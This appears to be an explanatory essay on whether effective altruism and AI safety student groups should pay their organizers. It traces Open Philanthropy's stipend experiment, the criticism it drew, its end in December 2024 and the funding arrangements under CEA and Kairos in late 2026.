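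| Where newcomers come from after the first year | Alices among new members, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the freshers' fair | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half from the fair, half through members | 25% | 17% | 14% |
| All through members | 25% | 10% | 4% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that a large difference in joining rates isn't enough to produce a spiral. The group must also recruit through its members or become less appealing to Alices as the Bobs take over. The critic expected something like this because organizers tend to inspire new organizers who like their methods. Recruiting at a freshers' fair stall every autumn makes a spiral less likely.

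All of this can happen without pay. A volunteer who wants to impress people in the movement by producing HEAs has the same reason to prefer Bob. A stipend could strengthen that incentive if the organizer expects the funder to check the number of HEAs before renewing it, but ending stipends would not remove the goal of producing HEAs. The critic mostly suggested changes to recruitment. Groups could stop thinking in terms of producing HEAs, ask friends outside the movement whether a new practice seems creepy, and offer pizza to people who dropped out of the course in exchange for honest feedback.

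An organizer who had worked in Cambridge since 2015 offered some support. At a freshers' fair, people at a related group's table, just past the EA one, overheard about ten groups of three saying that effective altruism was a cult. These students made up only 1 to 2 percent of the 2,000 to 3,000 who passed through. The true share was presumably higher, since most people don't discuss their suspicions where others can overhear them.

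Another commenter didn't want to change much over a few 18-year-olds who had looked at a stall for a few minutes, and cared more about capable people who had thought about the movement and decided against joining. The commenter also called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and said one could just as easily invent a Cindy and a Dennis, with the thoughtful sceptic joining and the aimless believer going to another stall. The commenter is right that the example is speculative. Counting who joins won't settle the question, because a group also needs to know who left and why, and few of those people will volunteer that information.

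### The Columbia resignation

Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* is the fullest description of these pressures by a former paid organizer. Three months after getting involved, he flew to a conference in San Francisco and then went to a retreat for longtermist organizers. Nearly everyone he met there told him that AI safety was the most important problem. He knew he shouldn't change his mind too much on that basis, but he came home convinced anyway and took several months to "sober up". People at EA events rewarded him socially for his new views. When he later doubted those views, he felt he had to justify himself in a way that believers did not.

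As president, Banerjee passed the pressure on. At the end of one introductory course, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two chose AI safety, two chose global health and one chose climate change. He encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and he did not follow up with the other three. Neither of the two had any background in AI, and he later took their choice as a sign of poor reasoning.

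Banerjee adopted these views before he became president, so the pay for leading the group can't explain his conversion. The free travel may have helped, but he mostly blamed the retreat, where newcomers hear confident claims for days and have no time to check them. He also suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence people, since those who become highly engaged often held similar views already. He objected to the pay mostly because it looked bad and did not make him take the role more seriously. He suggested limiting it to students who needed the money.

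Several readers were unconvinced by the story of the five participants. Two out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and people don't usually expect a student to know climate science before deciding that climate change is the most important problem. One reader suggested asking whether students could explain their reasons in their own words. Others said that experienced members had pressed them hard on why they worried about AI. The leader of an unpaid group at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of the problems Banerjee described. That group ran no introductory course and didn't try to convert anyone, so its approach to recruitment could explain the absence of those problems at least as well as the lack of pay.

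Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had felt similar social pressure. He noted that a group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. His best guess at a remedy was to make AI safety a separate movement, leaving effective altruism freer to ask what does the most good. One reader worried that the split would make each group's views even more uniform.

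Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, shared many of Banerjee's concerns. She said CEA most often declined to support a group because its organizers agreed with the ideas without really understanding them or the arguments around them. Interviewers tested for this by raising counterarguments, though she acknowledged that they sometimes accepted the wrong people. CEA still offered some stipends, but organizers now had to ask for them, and CEA held back part of the money until the end of the semester to check that they had done what it required. McCurdy said that being paid when she led a student group had let her spend time on it that would otherwise have gone to part-time jobs. Even so, CEA was considering ending its stipends and was still collecting data on whether they helped.

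## What the pay bought, and why the funder stopped it

McCurdy's stipend freed hours that would otherwise have gone to part-time jobs, and Open Philanthropy hoped its own money would do something similar. In Bergal and Zabel's August 2022 announcement, Zabel wrote the part explaining why the foundation wanted to pay organizers well.

### Zabel's case for paying

Zabel thought the work was very demanding. Organizers have to learn difficult subjects well enough to lead discussions with very bright students. They also mentor and manage people their own age, run large events and deal with personal conflicts, usually alongside a degree and without a full-time manager. Those who are good at it could often get jobs with more prestige and security.

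Zabel also relied on the foundation's survey of people working on its highest-priority projects. Student groups got about 4 to 5 percent of the credit assigned to all EA sources. The results differed greatly between universities, even among the top ones, and Zabel took this as a sign that moderately better organizers could help many more promising people. But a group can do well because of its location or a lucky year, and the survey could not show whether higher pay would produce better organizers.

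Zabel gave the example of a raise from $20 to $35 an hour that adds 5 percentage points to the chance of having a very strong group instead of a median one. The median group might have less than half as many strong members. Zabel was "pretty confident" that the raise would be worth the money, leaving other risks aside. For a student who organizes 450 hours a year, it would cost $6,750. Twenty such raises would cost $135,000 and produce, on average, one extra very strong group for a year. If each group has two organizers and both need the raise, the cost doubles.

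CEA had valued one more person in a high-impact career at roughly $10 million. Even if that figure was 50 times too high, one extra person would be worth $200,000, more than the $135,000. By this standard, almost no student wage looks too high.

But if other students' reactions to the pay lowered the chance of a very strong group by 5 points, they would cancel the whole gain, and the foundation would have spent the $6,750 for nothing. Suppose a very strong group has ten strong members and a median one has four. The raise then adds 5 percent of six, or 0.3 strong members a year. If the pay also drove away one such person about every three years, it would cancel that gain. The wages are so small next to the supposed value of the recruits that the decision depends almost entirely on whether pay attracts more good people than it repels, and Zabel had only anecdotes about that.

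Zabel acknowledged that the pay might look frivolous. But the foundation preferred to explain its unusual choices as far as it could rather than avoid good ones for fear of disapproval. Zabel thought this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to the foundation's goals.

This was harder to make work on a campus, where the organizer had to do the explaining. Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates were rough, difficult to follow and partly confidential, so an organizer could not simply show them to a sceptical first-year. Zabel expected AI safety groups to have less trouble, because people associate AI with the well-paid tech industry and because such groups don't claim to have found the best use of money.

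Zabel wasn't sure the higher pay would achieve as much as in the example, but called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

### Whether volunteers would have done as well

Zabel's example compares two rates of pay, but most student societies pay nothing. Bergal encouraged students to apply even if they would have done the same work for free. Bergal thought funding generally led people to do better work and showed others they could organize without making huge sacrifices. The foundation therefore knew that some of its money would go to people who would have volunteered.

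After the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped supporting university groups, a critic on the EA Forum argued that volunteers would have done most of the work it funded just as well. Nearly all other college clubs manage without paid organizers, and the critic thought an EA group would need them only once it had about 100 members, and by then it could raise the money itself.

The critic also mocked the idea of telling students that paying for one semester of organizing does about as much good as saving three children from malaria. At about $5,000 a life, this assumes that a semester of organizing costs about $15,000. At Open Philanthropy's top rate, one student working 15 hours a week would have earned about $9,000 in a semester. The critic's figure is therefore too high for one organizer but reasonable for two.

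Someone from the fund replied that groups with paid organizers seemed larger and more productive and had more measurable impact, but acknowledged that selection effects could explain some of the difference. Funders choose organizers who already look promising, and students who plan to put in long hours are more likely to apply. Groups run by these students would probably do better than average even without stipends. A fairer test would compare groups that narrowly won funding with groups that narrowly missed it. Open Philanthropy could have tried something like this, since it turned down a large share of its applicants.

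The fund's representative agreed that pay did some harm to the movement's reputation but doubted that the harm was large. Another reply was that the charge of hypocrisy depends on the pay doing little good. If paying an organizer does more good than the alternatives, a group that pays one is following its own advice.

### Why Open Philanthropy stopped

The experiment lasted about two and a half years. Before Rose announced in December 2024 that stipends for undergraduates would end, the foundation surveyed the organizers it funded. On average, stipends had increased their motivation, hours and self-assessed effectiveness. Some could not have organized at all without the money. Rose described the effect as "substantive" but not enormous. However, organizers also said that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to discuss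 their stipends because they worried about this reaction.

Rose gave no sample sizes, response rates or effect sizes, so "substantive" could mean two extra hours a week or ten. The organizers were also telling a funder whether its payments to them worked, which gave them a reason to overstate the benefits. Their reports of campus opinion were second-hand. A student who stayed away because of the pay would rarely have told the organizer why, so the harm may have been greater than the surveys suggest. It may also have been smaller, because organizers who felt awkward about being paid may have imagined disapproval.

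Rose called the decision difficult and said the foundation still thought as highly of student groups as before. Another argument against stipends was that undergraduates who organize groups in other fields seldom get paid for it. Rose also wanted organizers to spend their "weirdness points" wisely. The phrase refers to the idea that people will accept only so many strange things from a group before they stop listening, so the group should limit them to what matters most. An organizer already trying to explain why AI might cause a catastrophe is better off not having to defend a stipend too.

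Rose cited Rosenfeld's 2022 post about having to defend the movement's spending. By then Rosenfeld worked at Open Philanthropy. Rose acknowledged that the movement had spent much more freely in 2022 but thought some of the same dynamics still applied.

Zabel had planned to explain the pay, but two years later some organizers told Open Philanthropy that they would rather not mention it. Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends at AI safety groups too, where Zabel had expected them to look less odd.

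Open Philanthropy kept paying for food, rooms and retreats at groups outside effective altruism. Some universities find this unusual too, but Rose thought the benefits were larger relative to the costs. Graduate students also kept their stipends, at the same hourly rates. The original announcement had dropped these stipends by mistake, and Rose corrected it in January 2025, explaining that paying graduate students for their time is less unusual and that they give up more, on average, to organize.

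### Whether it was wasteful to give up stipends

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, strongly objected in the comments on Rose's post. He argued that a funder who chooses less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal wastes more money. Open Philanthropy staff had told him that university groups were a much better use of money than most of its other grants.

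Habryka also thought organizers would now find their funding harder to explain. Instead of just saying that the pay was cost-effective, as they could before, they would have to say that it probably still was, but that the funder had stopped it because people found it weird, even though most effective projects are weird. He expected the movement to lose more respect in the long run from this kind of reputation management than it had from the stipends.

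Another commenter suggested reading Habryka's reaction in the context of a long-running conflict between Lightcone and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. The conflict might explain his tone, but it doesn't affect the argument.

Zach Stein-Perlman called the argument circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed that ending stipends did less good overall, and that it evidently believed the opposite after counting the effect on students' opinions. If it was wrong about that effect, he said, it had made an ordinary mistake. Habryka answered that this reasoning could justify almost anything, including misdescribing the movement's principles whenever that led people to act better. He also thought that assuming students wouldn't understand cost-effectiveness was a bad way to start a relationship with them, since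 the club exists to teach it.

Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument about waste, because a stipend that puts off good recruits is less cost-effective whether or not their reaction is sensible. Habryka's worry about honesty is more serious, but Rose announced publicly that stipends helped organizers and that the foundation was ending them partly because of how they looked. Any concealment was by organizers who didn't want to talk about their stipends.

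The commenter David T questioned whether the stipends had been cost-effective, since paid organizers may do more than volunteers but not enough more to justify the cost. He also thought it made no sense to leave reputation out of the calculation, because an organizer's main job is to interest people who know little about the movement. Habryka agreed that he was only inferring that Open Philanthropy would still rate the stipends highly if it ignored reputation.

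The surveys could not settle David T's question without figures on how many extra hours students worked because they were paid. Suppose a student would have volunteered for 10 hours a week and works 15 when paid $25 an hour. The funder spends $375 a week and gets 5 extra hours, at $75 each. If the student could not have organized at all without pay, all 15 hours are extra and cost $25 each.

### Pay for students who need it

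This is also the best argument for a compromise several people suggested. Banerjee had wanted to limit pay to students who needed it. Jason, another commenter on Rose's post, proposed an exception for them, with hourly stipends no higher than their university's usual student wages. A funder could check whether applicants received need-based financial aid or were giving up a paid campus job. Jason worried that organizing had become a common way to start a career in the movement, and that unpaid roles would favour students whose families could support them.

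One organizer made a similar point in a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's post explaining the changes. The organizer ran a group alone and had expected to need a job to cover living costs, which would have been too much on top of studying and organizing. They called a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy "the single most important thing" that made the group possible.

Another commenter guessed that few funded organizers were in that position and that most wanted some reward for 8 to 20 hours of work a week. A third replied that nobody should have to be in financial difficulty to qualify, since it is normal for students to work. This commenter cited a survey of 10,000 British students in which 56 percent of full-time undergraduates had paid jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week. Three quarters of those with jobs said they worked to meet their living costs. Many fellows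 organized for up to 15 hours a week, so a stipend could let them organize instead of working a typical student job for about the same hours.

A need-based stipend at campus wages would also be much easier to defend to other students than the rates the *Washington Post* reported. Its main drawback is that applicants would have to disclose their finances, and other students might guess why some organizers were paid and others weren't. Rose's announcement did not discuss this option.

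### Who can be paid in late 2026

In late 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2023) paid organizers a small stipend of $1,500 per semester for 5 to 7 hours a week, or roughly $14 to $20 an hour over 15 weeks. When CEA took over funding for EA groups from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, it decided not to pay part-time organizers for the time being. It cited the same worries as Rose and its own limited capacity, and said it would look into the question further.

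The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) still doesn't pay student organizers. Its Organizer Support Program, which provides mentors, offered no stipend in the autumn 2026 round, though CEA asked people to get in touch if this affected their ability to apply. CEA now promotes organizing as a "volunteer" role. Its Group Support Grants usually give groups between $400 and $9,000 a year for expenses, depending on their size and the local cost of living. The guidelines allow up to $6 a person for snacks at an event and $150 a person for a two-night retreat, but they don't allow payment for anyone's time.

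AI safety groups moved to Kairos in July 2025. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) promised them about as much funding as before. Each group first gets $500, then a budget that its organizers draw up with a mentor. Groups without a legal entity spend the money through a capped card, so it doesn't pass through an organizer's bank account. Selected graduate students could also receive stipends, which *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) listed again for the round that closed in July 2026.

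| Organizer | Pay for time, late 2026 | Group expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate, EA group | None from CEA | CEA |
| Graduate student, EA group | None from CEA | CEA |
| Undergraduate, AI safety group | None from Kairos | Kairos |
| Graduate student, AI safety group | Can apply to Kairos | Kairos |

Rose's reasons for paying graduate students apply equally to graduate students who run EA groups, but the handover left them without a stipend. Organizations with full-time staff who run programmes for university students can still apply to Coefficient Giving directly. Coefficient Giving's programme still accepted student groups on biosecurity or forecasting in early 2025, but it doesn't name a successor for them.

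Total funding for student groups has not fallen. In 2026, Kairos announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Kairos' Pathfinder programme had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. According to its *Head of Groups* job advertisement, Kairos has $9.5 million to support AI safety groups over the next two years, more than the $5.9 million Open Philanthropy recommended for fellows on all subjects between mid-2022 and April 2024. Kairos is also considering hiring full-time organizers in key regions, who would each serve several groups.
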